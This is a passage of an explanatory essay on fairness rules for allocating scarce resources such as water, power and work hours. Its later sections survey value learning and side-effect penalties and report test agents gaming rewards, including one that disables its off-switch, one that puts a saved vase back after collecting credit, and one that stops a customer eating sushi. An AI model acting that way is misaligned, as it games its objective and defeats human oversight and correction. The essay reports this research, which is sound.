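The rule also affects what people have reason to report. Users get more water under the sum by exaggerating how much each unit helps them, and under maximin by understating it. If the estate claimed to gain 1 per unit instead of 3, its share under maximin would double from 3 units to 6. Neither lie works under the Nash product, though a user could still lie about the starting point.

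### Weights, minimums and absolute priority

A designer who wants to keep maximizing a sum can multiply the farm's utility by a weight. In this example, the farm gets no water if the weight is below 3 and all of it if the weight is above 3. At exactly 3, every split has the same score. Changing the weight shifts water more gradually when each extra unit does less good than the last, but it offers little control when gains are proportional to water.

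Weights based on rank have a similar problem. Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, describe a Gini welfare function, which sorts people from worst to best off and gives the largest weight to the worst off. If the better-off member's weight is half the worse-off member's, the estate still gets all the water, but if it is less than a third, the result jumps to (9, 9).

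A guaranteed minimum makes it easier to control how much the farm receives. If the farm must receive at least 4 units of water, the controller sends it exactly 4 and the estate the other 8. The estate's utility is then 24 and the farm's is 4, for a total of 28. Raising the minimum by one unit would lower the estate's utility by 3 and raise the farm's by 1, so the total would fall by 2. This fall is the minimum's shadow price, which most optimisation software reports along with the solution. The whole guarantee lowers the total by 8, from 36 to 28.

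The shadow price also links minimums to weights. Adding that price, 2, to the farm's original weight of 1 gives 3. At that weight, a unit adds the same amount to the controller's objective whether it goes to the farm or the estate, so the weight alone wouldn't make the controller stop at 4 units.

The difference matters when conditions change. Suppose a heatwave raises the estate's gain from 3 per unit to 10.

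| Rule | Farm's water when the estate gains 3 per unit | Farm's water when the estate gains 10 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Farm's utility counts four times | 12 | 0 |
| Minimum of 4 units | 4 | 4 |
| Nash product | 6 | 6 |
| Maximin | 9 | 10.9 |

The weight limits how much the valley will give up for the farm, but not how much the farm may lose. The minimum limits the farm's loss but not what the valley gives up to prevent it, and its shadow price rises from 2 to 9. Maximin gives the worst-off member absolute priority, so no gain to the estate can justify leaving the farm worse off than it needs to be. The estate needs less water to reach any given level in the heatwave, and under maximin the water saved goes to the farm.

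A minimum seems the best of these for something a person can't do without, such as drinking water or enough irrigation to keep trees alive. It is a poor way to share what is left, because the farm gets only 4 units, however little the estate would gain from the rest. Designers can guarantee the minimum and divide the remainder with the Nash product or a moderate *α*.

Minimums can also be impossible to meet. If the reservoir holds only 3 units, no plan can give the farm 4, and the software will find no solution. The designers must decide beforehand which guarantee to relax, or allow a shortfall with a heavy penalty. They also need to know whether the minimum is enough to be useful. If the farm's crop dies with anything less than 7 units, a guarantee of 4 wastes water without saving the crop.

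Timing matters for the same reason. *A Multiobjective Water Allocation Model for Economic Efficiency and Environmental Sustainability* (Sultana, Rizvi and Wadhawan, 2026) plans irrigation in north-western Bangladesh with minimum areas for particular crops and limits on canal capacity. Its target for the river is the whole flow from November to April and a smaller share in the monsoon. The farm in the valley would likewise need a larger guarantee in the weeks before harvest than in winter.

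Sultana and colleagues also found that an earlier model lacked an obvious constraint against negative pumping. When crops needed no water, the model let pumping fall below zero and counted the result as income. So an optimiser can exploit a missing constraint as easily as a missing term in the objective.

### Stability as a limit

The valley's designers made stability the quantity to maximise, and the controller steadied the total by passing all of the town's swings on to the farm. The town needs the canal not to overflow, the reservoir not to run dry and the grid not to fail. Staying inside a safe range provides most of the benefit, so the town gains little more from a perfectly steady total.

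Suppose the canal works safely as long as the standard deviation of total deliveries is at most 6 units. The designers can make that limit a constraint and have the controller keep the farm's supply as steady as possible within it. The controller then passes only 40% of the town's swings on to the farm. The farm gets 14 units in mild weeks and 6 in hot ones, instead of 20 and 0, and the total varies between 94 and 106.

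Another advantage of writing stability as a limit is that the shadow price measures how much the farm would lose under a stricter limit. Engineers can then check whether their safety margin is worth that loss. If stability is the objective, they don't have to decide how much of it is enough.

A cut-off doesn't suit every kind of stability. If each swing in flow wears out the pumps a little, a steadier flow is always worth something, and a small term in the objective describes that better. Someone also has to choose the cut-off, and a careless choice can be dangerous. Power engineers face this problem when they decide which lines to switch off in fire weather.

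### Power shutoffs in fire weather

Power lines can start wildfires, so utilities in the western United States switch some of them off on dangerous days. Several combinations of lines may reduce the risk by about the same amount but cut power to different towns. *Sharing the Load* (Kody, West and Molzahn, 2022) tests ways of choosing among these combinations so that the same places don't lose power every time.

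Kody and colleagues used a synthetic network with 73 connection points and 120 lines, placed on a map of southern California and parts of Arizona and Nevada. They simulated ten days of high fire risk in June 2021, using real fire forecasts and demand patterns from California. For each day, the program first found the plan with the best balance of fire risk and lost power. It then looked for a fairer plan whose fire risk was at most 5% higher. They chose 5% partly because estimates of fire risk are at least that uncertain.

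They compared three ways of measuring fairness. One was the largest total loss of power at any connection point. Another was the range, the gap between the largest and smallest losses. The remaining method gave more weight to places that had already lost power:

$$\text{unfairness today} = \frac{\sum_n S_n\, s_n}{\sum_n S_n\, d_n}$$

Here *s<sub>n</sub>* is the power that place *n* loses today, *d<sub>n</sub>* is its demand, and *S<sub>n</sub>* is the power it lost on earlier days. Each day's loss counts 10% less with every day that passes. The objective therefore gives a larger penalty for cutting off a place that has lost a lot of power recently.

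In the plan Kody and colleagues illustrate, these weights spread the losses much more evenly, while total lost power rose by 1% and fire risk by 0.3%. With a strong emphasis on fairness, the range method made losses nearly equal but increased the total by 30%. The researchers suspect that the program cut off power unnecessarily in some places to bring their losses closer to those of the worst-hit places.

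The same problem would arise in the valley if the controller minimised the gap between the estate's utility and the farm's, because giving water to neither would score as well as (9, 9). The alpha-fair formulas avoid this because a gain to one person never lowers the score when nobody else loses.

The weights in *Sharing the Load* also address small losses that keep falling on the same people, which a one-day rule misses. In the valley, each closure of the farm's gate would make the next one harder to justify. But fairness may require losing more power on real grids than on the test network, where many generators and alternative routes let operators switch off lines without losing much. Results also became erratic when the program put more emphasis on fairness, perhaps because it planned only one day at a time.

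Cheng and Zhao's *Impacts of Risk Metrics for Wildfire-Driven Public Safety Power Shutoffs* also treats fire risk as a limit, and compares two ways of measuring it on a version of the same network. One measure adds up the fire danger along each line that is switched on. The other estimates the amount of electricity that customers would lose if fires damaged each line. With no tolerance for risk, the plans based on these measures differed on 76.9% of the lines. The plan based on fire danger cost about $1.69 million and met 97.6% of demand, while the plan based on lost electricity cost $0.83 million and met 99.7%.

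Cheng and Zhao present this as an advantage of the measure based on lost electricity. But a limit, like an objective, protects only what its measure includes. This measure counts customers' lost power and not the homes a fire might burn, so a plan based on it could keep lines running through areas of high fire danger and still have a measured risk of zero.

### Irrigation design in Sinaloa

The vast majority of work on allocating farm resources maximises the sum, according to *Fairness-Guided Design of Water Distribution Systems for Agricultural Lands* (2019), a conference abstract. The related article, *Fairness-guided design of water distribution networks for agricultural lands* (2019), compares the sum with maximin and the Nash product on a case in the Mexican state of Sinaloa. It uses each in turn to choose a water network and divide the water among farmlands of different sizes over several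 seasons.

The sum tended to favour the large landholders. It also left the answer ambiguous, because different allocations tied for the best score. In the valley, for example, if the estate and the farm both gained 1 from each unit of water, every split would total 12, and the software would return whichever it happened to find.

Maximin favoured the smaller landholders but led to more expensive networks. It was also ambiguous, because once the worst-off farm has as much as it can get, plain maximin does not rank the possible outcomes for the others. The Nash product gave a single answer and balanced large and small landholders more systematically.

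This supports the Nash product for irrigation design, but the study compared plans in a model, not harvests on real farms. Getting a single answer is convenient for an engineer, but it isn't evidence that the answer is fair. If two splits are equally good, people could choose between them by a coin toss or a vote.

### Drought years

The Sinaloa abstract says fairness measures matter most when resources are scarce, but emergency medicine often gives fairness less weight in those conditions. Hospitals normally treat the sickest patients first, but in a disaster they may give priority to those most likely to survive. New York's 2015 guidelines for allocating ventilators in an influenza pandemic made saving the most lives their main goal.

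Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, study welfare functions that change in this way. They illustrate a difficulty with two patients, whose survival chances are 20% and 60%, and one ventilator that would multiply either chance by 1.5. The planner uses the average when welfare is below 40%, which counts as a crisis, and maximin when it is higher. If the planner uses the average, the healthier patient gets the ventilator and welfare is 55%, so there is no crisis and the planner should have used maximin. If the planner uses maximin, the sicker patient gets it and welfare is 30%, so there is a crisis and the planner should have used the average.

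Their solution requires the welfare level to agree with the rule that produced it. In the simplest version,

$$v = (1 - v)\,\bar{u} + v\,u_{\min}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \frac{\bar{u}}{1 + \bar{u} - u_{\min}}$$

where *v* is the welfare level, *ū* is average utility and *u*<sub>min</sub> is the utility of the worst-off person. The worst-off person counts for more as welfare rises. In the example, treating the healthier patient scores 0.407 and treating the sicker one 0.391, so the healthier patient gets the ventilator.

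Echenique and colleagues also describe the opposite kind of rule, which gives more priority to the worst off in bad times. They cite governments that moved education money towards vulnerable students in a crisis.

A drought is more like a pandemic ward or a school budget depending largely on whether a partial share of water is still useful. If the farm and the estate's orchard each need 8 units to survive and the valley has 12, an equal split kills both, so it is better to save one and compensate the owner of the other. If each crop shrinks gradually as water runs short, the two families can share the shortage, and the case for protecting the poorer one is stronger than in a good year.

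### Work schedules

The picking crew needs working hours rather than water, and employers already use optimisation software to schedule those. CEPS's *Algorithmic management isn't the problem* (2025), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, cites a survey by the European Commission's research centre in which one in four workers in the EU had their schedules allocated automatically. Most of this software works from predicted demand, coverage rules and cost limits. CEPS argues that it could also include the hours each worker wants, minimum rest periods and preferred colleagues, because standard methods can handle several objectives at once.

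CEPS doesn't test this proposal, but it notes that some systems in healthcare, education and business already include work-life balance, stable schedules or workers' preferences in their objectives. It takes these systems as proof that employers can improve people's experience of work and still meet their main constraints, though it gives no figures for the cost.

The crew loses afternoons because the controller cuts power, so an objective that included the crew's hours could prevent some of those losses. The crew's season still wouldn't be completely predictable, because no software can control when peaches ripen.

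Guaranteed hours could help the crew, but only the people the estate hires. If a week's picking needs 600 hours and every picker must get at least 30, the estate can hire no more than 20 people. Five others who would have accepted shorter hours get no work. The estate might also cut pay or buy machinery to cover its risk. A rule that makes the controller pay for afternoons it cancels would shift the cost toward the source of the cancellations.

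CEPS wants workers to help choose the objectives before an employer buys the software. It gives the example of a 2021 German law that lets works councils, which represent a company's employees, bring in their own technical experts. A crew that stays six weeks would probably need a permanent organisation to negotiate for it.

### What language models do when asked to allocate

Designers might hope to avoid choosing a formula by letting a language model decide. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on such decisions. In each of 63 cases, a model assigned 50 tasks, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of differing ability. Receiving a task counted as a benefit, like being given work, though nobody gained or lost anything because the recipients were models.

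Shi and colleagues measured efficiency as correct answers divided by cost. They measured fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so it is 1 when all recipients get the same number of tasks and approaches 0 when one recipient gets them all. Their overall score multiplies fairness by efficiency, unlike the Nash product, which multiplies the utilities of individual people.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
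|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (highest-scoring model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Fewest tasks so far goes next | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Best performers so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian tendency, meaning that they sacrifice equality for total output. Their comparison with simple rules casts doubt on this. Every model was less equal than random choice, but the most efficient one scored only 69.46, little more than half the score of the best-performers rule, and a truly utilitarian model would have scored much higher. Some of the highly rated chat models relied too much on the initial ability ratings and too little on how the recipients then performed, which is bad for both efficiency and fairness.

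The models were also easy to influence. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening ten of the models with penalties for inequality, or promising them rewards for equality, raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6 or 7 points.

Both the fewest-tasks rule and the best-performers rule scored higher than all 20 models, and anyone can check what those rules will do. Newer models may do better, and allocating quiz questions is very different from allocating water. But if a valley used a language model as its controller, its welfare function would change with the wording of the instructions.

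### The price of fairness

The usual objection to all these rules is that they reduce the group's total. In 2011 Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis defined the price of fairness as the share of the greatest possible total that is lost under a fair rule. In the valley, that share is a third under the Nash product (24 instead of 36) and half under maximin.

They also calculated how high the price could go. If *n* people could each reach the same maximum utility when the system served only them, the price is at most

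$$1 - \frac{2\sqrt{n} - 1}{n} \ \text{ for the Nash product,} \qquad 1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2} \ \text{ for maximin}$$

With two people, the limits are 8.6% and 11.1%. With a hundred, they are 81% and 96%. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* lowers the 8.6% limit to 6.7%. The formulas assume that the set of possible utilities is convex, which means that any mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible.

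The valley's price of fairness is far above the limits for two people because its members have unequal maximums. The estate could reach 36 and the farm only 12. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* shows that unequal maximums raise the possible price of fairness, which is highest when one person could gain a great deal and everyone else very little.

Designers can sometimes make the maximums equal by measuring each person's utility as a fraction of the most that person could get. In the valley, each side's fraction would then equal its share of the water, so the fractions would add up to 1 under any split and the price of fairness would be zero. Nothing about the water has changed, so the price, like the sum, depends on how the units are compared. Sometimes the units have a common meaning. In the manuscript's example of kidney transplants, planners count the years of healthy life that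 each patient would gain, and rescaling those years would hide a real loss.

The limits also describe the worst case. In the power shutoff simulation, a fairer plan worsened the aggregate result by about 1%. The loss can reach 81% with a hundred users, but a designer should calculate it for the actual system before deciding that fairness sacrifices too much.

Someone who rejects the sum can also object to the word "price", because it implies that the greatest total is the correct starting point and anything else is a loss. One could as easily say that the sum has a price of 9 for the farm, the utility it would have had under maximin. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, accept that the "right" objective is rather nebulous. Their measure is still useful, because people choosing a rule should know what others lose under it.

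### Bad data and hopeless cases

Rules that favour the worst off depend heavily on the lowest utility. Suppose a plan gives the estate a utility of 18 and the farm 1, but a faulty meter records the farm's utility as 0.1. The Nash product falls from 18 to 1.8. A plan that gives them 3 and 1, with a product of 3, now appears better, although it gives the estate far less and the farm no more.

Pardeshi and colleagues show that when plans are scored with a weighted power mean, errors in people's utilities can change the score by at most the largest error multiplied by *u*<sub>max</sub>/*u*<sub>min</sub>, the ratio of the highest possible utility to the lowest. If utilities run from 0.5 to 20, an error of 0.1 can shift the score by at most 4. Weighted power means include the sum, the Nash product and maximin, and they rank plans in the same order as the alpha-fair formulas when everyone has equal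 weight.

This limit is much too pessimistic for plain maximin, since the lowest utility can't change by more than the largest error. But maximin can let one person determine the whole decision. If salt had ruined the farm's soil, so that each unit of water added only 0.01 to its utility, maximin would still send the farm 11.96 of the 12 units, leaving both sides with a utility of 0.12. If the farm gained nothing from water, every plan would have a minimum utility and a Nash product of zero, so neither rule could choose between the plans.

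To reduce these problems, designers can check the lowest figures by hand, which takes little work because there are few of them. They can also use a version of maximin that compares the next worst-off person after a tie, so it can still rank the options when someone is beyond help. Measuring each person against their own maximum would divide the water equally in the salt example, but it would also ignore how little the farm gains. A minimum based on need also avoids the problem, because the farm can't take more than its guarantee.

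### Lobbying and official weights

Weights can also attract lobbyists. If officials set them separately for each project, every group has a reason to argue that its case is special, which worried the planners of the 1960s. Publishing one formula in advance makes this harder, but people can then try to change the facts that go into it. In the valley, for example, the estate could register as two companies. The Nash product would then give 4 units to each of the three members, so the estate would get 8 units instead of 6. Counting people instead of companies would prevent this, provided the count includes hired workers.

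Governments that use weights mostly base them on income. The usual formula is

$$\text{weight} = \left(\frac{\text{median income}}{\text{person's income}}\right)^{\eta}$$

where *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. It does the same job as *α* in the alpha-fair family. In 2023 the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing federal regulations, to let agencies use such weights, with *η* set at 1.4. A dollar would then count about 2.6 times as much to a household on half the median income, and about 0.4 times as much to one on twice the median.

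In the valley, if the farming family earns half the median income and the estate's owner earns twice the median, these weights lower the estate's figure from 3 per unit to 1.1 and raise the farm's from 1 to 2.6, assuming the original figures are in dollars. All the water would then go to the farm. Critics of weights can fairly object that the family might prefer some of the estate's extra income to the water, and that a payment would cost the valley less. The strength of that objection depends on how likely someone is to make the payment.

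American agencies had little time to try the formula because in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw the revision and restore the 2003 version, which calls for a description of who gains and who loses but provides no weights.

Britain's Green Book, the Treasury's guide to judging public spending, has allowed similar weights, with *η* at 1.3. Its recent changes concern places more than incomes. In June 2025, a Treasury review announced "place-based business cases", which assess the projects that one area needs, such as housing and transport, as a package. This could help a small town whose losses barely show in a national total, but it would do less for seasonal workers, whose homes may be elsewhere.

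### Fairness between groups

A rule that treats groups fairly can still be unfair to people inside them. If the controller applied maximin to the average utility of each group, the farms and the crew could be equal at 10 while half the pickers were at 16 and the other half at 4. This might happen if the estate's foreman always sent the same people home.

The choice of groups can also hide a loss. In *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids* (2025), Pollack, Piansky and colleagues modelled where to bury power lines on a synthetic version of the Texas grid. They tested spending rules based on Justice40, a Biden administration policy that directed 40% of the benefits of certain federal investments to disadvantaged communities. Officials identified those communities with an index that combined many measures of hardship.

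In the model, these rules failed to reduce power cuts for Indigenous communities. Pollack and colleagues think they probably failed because combining so many measures loses information, and because one definition of vulnerability doesn't suit every hazard. They instead set the program to minimise the percentage of power lost by whichever population group lost most. This protects each listed group directly, but it can miss a household whose group is doing well on average.

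Using data on individuals to target aid costs money that could have gone to the aid itself. In *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) compare giving aid to whole groups with choosing people one by one. In their model, aid to groups does more good in total when budgets are small, data are expensive, average welfare is low, inequality is high and individual need is hard to predict. Choosing individuals also raises a privacy concern, because anyone who learns that a person receives poverty relief also learns that the person is poor. But Jacobsen and Kohli find that adding a formal privacy guarantee makes little difference to which method is better.

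Their comparison is about total benefit, so it doesn't resolve the complaint of a poor picker in a group that looks comfortable. It does suggest that the valley could sensibly direct most of its help to groups first, then let anyone whose own hours or water fall below the guaranteed minimum make a claim. The designers would then need detailed records only for people who make claims.

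## Learning the interests that designers left out

A claims process helps the farm and the picking crew only after they have lost something, and only if they come forward. Value learning methods are meant to find out earlier what matters to them, by having a system infer what people care about from their choices, corrections or behaviour. These methods, and some related penalties for side effects, treat the designers' written objective as incomplete.

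### A harvest delivery of unknown importance

Suppose the valley's controller finds a plan that improves its score by 2 but cuts a delivery to the small farm in harvest week. The written objective has no term for harvest deliveries, so taken literally, it values the plan at +2. A more careful controller could allow for an omission by assigning equal odds to the delivery having a weight of 0, in which case losing it doesn't matter, and a weight of 5.

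| Choice | If the weight is 0 | If the weight is 5 | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the delivery | +2 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first, at a cost of 0.2 | +1.8 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

Asking is worthwhile when the answer is likely enough to change the decision. If the chance that the delivery matters is below about 7%, the controller does better to cut without asking. If the chance is above 90%, it does better to leave the delivery alone without asking. Whether the controller should ask therefore depends heavily on where it gets its estimate of that chance.

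### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, derive the odds from the way designers work. Designers write an objective (or "reward function", in this literature) with certain situations in mind and check that it works there. The written objective is then good evidence of what they want in those situations and poor evidence about any others. In simplified notation,

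$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^{*}) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, U(\tilde{w};\, w^{*})\big)$$

where *w̃* is the objective the designers wrote and *w\** is a candidate for what they really want. *U* is how well things turn out, judged by *w\**, when the system follows *w̃* in the test environment. A higher *β* means more skilful designers. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each candidate.

Suppose the valley's designers tested the controller only on winter records, which contain no harvest deliveries to cut. Their objective would have worked equally well in those tests whether the true weight was 0 or 5, so the odds between the two weights stay even and the controller asks.

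Now suppose the tests did include a harvest, and the designers chose an objective that cuts the delivery over one that doesn't. With *β* at 1, they would make that choice 88% of the time if the weight were 0, but only about 5% of the time if it were 5. The chance that the delivery matters therefore drops from 50% to about 5%, and the controller cuts without asking. This is reasonable if the designers looked at what happened to the farm. If they looked only at the valley's totals, they overlooked the farm, and the controller wrongly treats their choice as evidence that the delivery doesn't matter. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, make the general criticism that the method assumes the written objective is correct for the environment its designers had in mind.

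Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on a simulated robot that had to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training maps had only dirt and grass, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. A robot that followed its objective literally could drive through the lava. The robot that used inverse reward design reliably avoided it when its sensors had a separate signal for each type of terrain. It still did well with 50 raw measurements per square and no lava signal, but did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target and labelled some of the lava as target.

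Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also had the robot plan for the worst candidate weights, because averaging over the candidates is the same as using their mean, which discards the uncertainty. If the harvest delivery had a weight of either 0 or 3, for example, the mean would be 1.5 and the controller would cut the delivery for an expected gain of 0.5. In the worst case, a weight of 3, cutting it would mean a loss of 1, so a controller planning for that case would leave the delivery alone. The drawback is that the robot also avoids good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in the paper's example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer questions will work better.

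*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) asks people whether they prefer the behavior of a trained system or that of a reference system. The method then corrects the objective only where it gave a high score by mistake. In one example, which is close to the valley's problem, vehicles trained to raise the average speed of traffic may block the on-ramps to a highway. In the valley, people could compare a summer under the controller with one under the old canal manager, provided they saw the results farm by farm. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a system to cope with a set of plausible objectives.

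### Assistance games

An assistance game models a person and a machine that share one objective, which only the person knows. The machine has to infer the objective from what the person does, and its success depends on the true objective, not on its current guess. This gives it a reason to ask the person, as in the harvest example, and removes a reason to deceive them, since deception wouldn't improve the true result.

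*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a version in which the machine can hand the decision to the person, who sometimes makes random errors. These errors make asking less valuable. If the person in the harvest example gives the wrong answer one time in ten, asking is worth 0.55 instead of 0.8. Asking is still better than leaving the delivery alone as long as the person is wrong less than about a third of the time.

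*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and a machine that play an assistance game repeatedly. The machine sees each of the person's actions but never the preference behind it, and the paper measures how well the two do together. A canal manager and an automated controller could improve this way over several seasons, as the manager learned which signals the controller interpreted correctly.

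According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most early tests had about ten possible goals at most, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid. The paper's own test environment has about 10<sup>400</sup>. A real valley is somewhere in between. If it has 20 features and ten possible weights for each, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible objectives.

The standard model includes only one person, so someone in the valley has to fill that role. If it is the town's water engineer, the controller may learn exactly what the engineer wants, ask whenever it is unsure, and still close the farm's gate. Including everyone means deciding what to do when they disagree, which is a separate problem.

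### Evidence in a tended field

People also leave evidence of what they want in the places where they live. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves by the time a machine arrives. If an unbroken vase stands in the middle of a room, someone has probably been walking around it.

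Their method infers people's preferences without a survey. It models how a person with each possible set of preferences would have behaved before the machine arrived, and favours the preferences most likely to have produced what the machine now observes. Suppose the ditch on the valley's small farm would be clear nine times in ten if someone cared about the field, but only one time in twenty if nobody did. If the initial probability that someone cares is 50%, seeing a clear ditch raises it to about 95%.

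In simulated rooms, the method avoided breaking a vase and a toy train although its instructions mentioned neither. Given no task, it began picking apples because there were already some in a basket. In another test, it inferred from a missing battery and a running train that it should use the last battery to keep the train going. Methods that simply penalised change treated using the battery as a harmful side effect. Shah and colleagues are unsure whether they want a machine to take on tasks this way, because it may do what it has inferred instead of what someone asked for.

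It failed when the vase was far from any route the person would have taken. An unbroken vase tells the machine nothing if nobody was ever likely to break it. For the same reason, a packing shed that has always had power is weak evidence that anyone needs it, if nobody had a reason to cut the power before the controller arrived. (The method did avoid the distant vase when it was unsure where the person had started, because it then considered more routes.)

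The method also depends on how long it assumes people have been at work. Someone who picked two apples in a few minutes probably cares about apples, but someone who picked only two all day probably doesn't. A controller that assumed the crew had all year to pick the estate's fruit, when they had only six weeks, could badly underestimate how much the picking matters.

### Penalties for side effects

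Other methods develop the general penalty on change that Amodei and colleagues suggested, without trying to learn what anyone wants. Krakovna and colleagues write the total reward as the task reward minus *β* × *d*, where *d* measures how far the world has moved from a baseline and *β* sets the size of the penalty. The choice of baseline matters a great deal.

The obvious baseline, the world as the machine found it, gives the machine a reason to stop people from changing anything. In one test on a small grid, a machine took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. A controller that compared the valley with its state on the first day of harvest would have a reason to stop the picking, because picked fruit can't go back on the tree.

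Comparing the world with what would have happened if the machine had never acted causes a different problem. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded a machine for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt. Under some versions of the penalty, the machine took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and put it back. A controller could likewise earn credit for saving the farm's trees on Monday and then let them die on Tuesday.

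Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and following both possibilities forward to catch delayed effects. This avoided both problems in their tests, but designers must still define "doing nothing". In their example, a car on a winding road will crash if the driver does nothing, so spilling coffee in it incurs no penalty. If the farm's gate closes every night unless the controller reopens it, keeping the farm dry counts as doing nothing, but if the gate stays open by default, closing it incurs the full penalty.

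The measure of distance matters too. Some penalties ask only whether the machine can still get back to the baseline, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all the states the machine could otherwise have reached:

$$d = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

*R*(*x*; *s*) measures how easily the machine can get from *x* to *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The current state is *s<sub>t</sub>* and the baseline is *s′<sub>t</sub>*. Suppose the designers list ten possible states of the valley at the end of the season, and closing the gate in harvest week rules out the four in which the farm sells a crop. The penalty measure is then 0.4, and a plan that gains 2 isn't worthwhile if *β* is above 5. The exact form of the method needs a figure for every pair of states, which is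 practical only on small grids.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise any change in the machine's ability to pursue a list of other goals. Surprisingly, the goals can be random. They used 30 by default, and in one test five were enough. This seems to work because many goals depend on the same things. Broken factory equipment, for example, gets in the way of making almost anything. They penalise gains in ability as well as losses, so the machine has less reason to stop people from switching it off. But their simplest version, which looked only one step ahead, still disabled its off-switch in a test because the benefit came later. Looking only one step ahead would be a serious fault in the valley, where a tree that has missed its water still looks healthy the next morning.

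### Counting other people's prospects

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, Turner and colleagues' method, both measure what the machine itself will be able to do, and sending the crew home at noon doesn't make the controller any less able to run the pumps tomorrow.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, measure what other people will be able to do or gain. When the machine finishes its task in state *s*, it receives an extra reward of

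$$\alpha \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s)$$

where each *V* is one possibility for how good that state is for someone else, *P*(*V*) is its probability, and *α* is a "caring coefficient". (The full formula also discounts later rewards.) At zero, the machine ignores everyone else. Variants of the formula count only the person who would be worst off, or penalise harm without rewarding help.

In one test, two workers each needed the only key to a factory. The first worker used a version of the formula for people who act at the same time, while the second followed a fixed routine. Scores are negative because every step subtracts a point.

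| Caring coefficient | First worker | Second worker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key loses the first worker one point and saves the second worker 90, so the first worker returns it only if the coefficient is above 1/90, or about 0.011. That little consideration is enough to achieve the full possible gain in the total, and raising the coefficient above 1 only changes who waits. The valley may have similar opportunities. For example, the controller might be able to cool the packing shed early in the morning, when power is plentiful, and spare the crew with almost no loss to the town.

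A large coefficient for one person can harm another. In another example, three people need to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden owned by one of them. If the owner's coefficient is 1, the machine walks around the garden. If it is 10, the machine gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third person to take the long way too.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume the machine already has estimates of what each outcome is worth to other people. They suggest designers could get these by watching the environment, simulating it or asking many people, but they don't attempt this. They also acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. Since the extra reward arrives only when the task ends, a machine could avoid a negative one by never finishing.

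### Learning named values and when they apply

A learned objective can be hard to check, because its fitted numbers don't show which values they represent. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) therefore start with a list of named values. Their method learns how far each action or outcome serves each value, and then how much weight a particular person gives to each. It learns from demonstrations and choices between pairs of behaviours. They test it on a simulated firefighter and on drivers choosing routes on a road network inspired by Shanghai's.

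In the valley, the named values might be steady supply and a secure harvest. If the records showed that the canal manager gave a secure harvest half the weight of steady supply, the farming family could object to that figure. They couldn't do that with a neural network's unlabelled parameters. But the crew's hours would still get no weight unless somebody had included paid work among the named values.

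Weights can also change with the situation. Zhou and colleagues argue that many failures come from pursuing the wrong objective for the circumstances, not from a lack of ability. They want a system to work out which objectives apply, which are firm limits, and whose interests count before it optimises anything. It could also choose to ask, refuse, or pass a decision to a person. In the valley, the farm's water might be a preference in winter and a firm limit in harvest week. This fits the case well, but it relies heavily on classifying each week correctly. If the controller failed to recognise an early harvest, the limit wouldn't apply when the farm needed it.

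### Features the learner cannot represent

All of these methods choose among objectives that the system can express, so they can't learn a concern that is missing from its description of the world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limit. If they had described terrain only by its red, green and blue colour values, they say, probably no objective available to the robot would have been close to the right one.

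Their experiment also partly answers this objection. The robot didn't need a signal labelled "lava" as long as its raw measurements were different there. Similarly, a controller that records the packing shed's power every few minutes could detect that the pattern on hot afternoons is unlike anything in its tests and flag it for human review, even without data on pickers' earnings. It won't have the information to do this if engineers first reduce each day to "normal", "hot" or "dry", or if it receives only the valley's totals.

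### Choices that fit many different values

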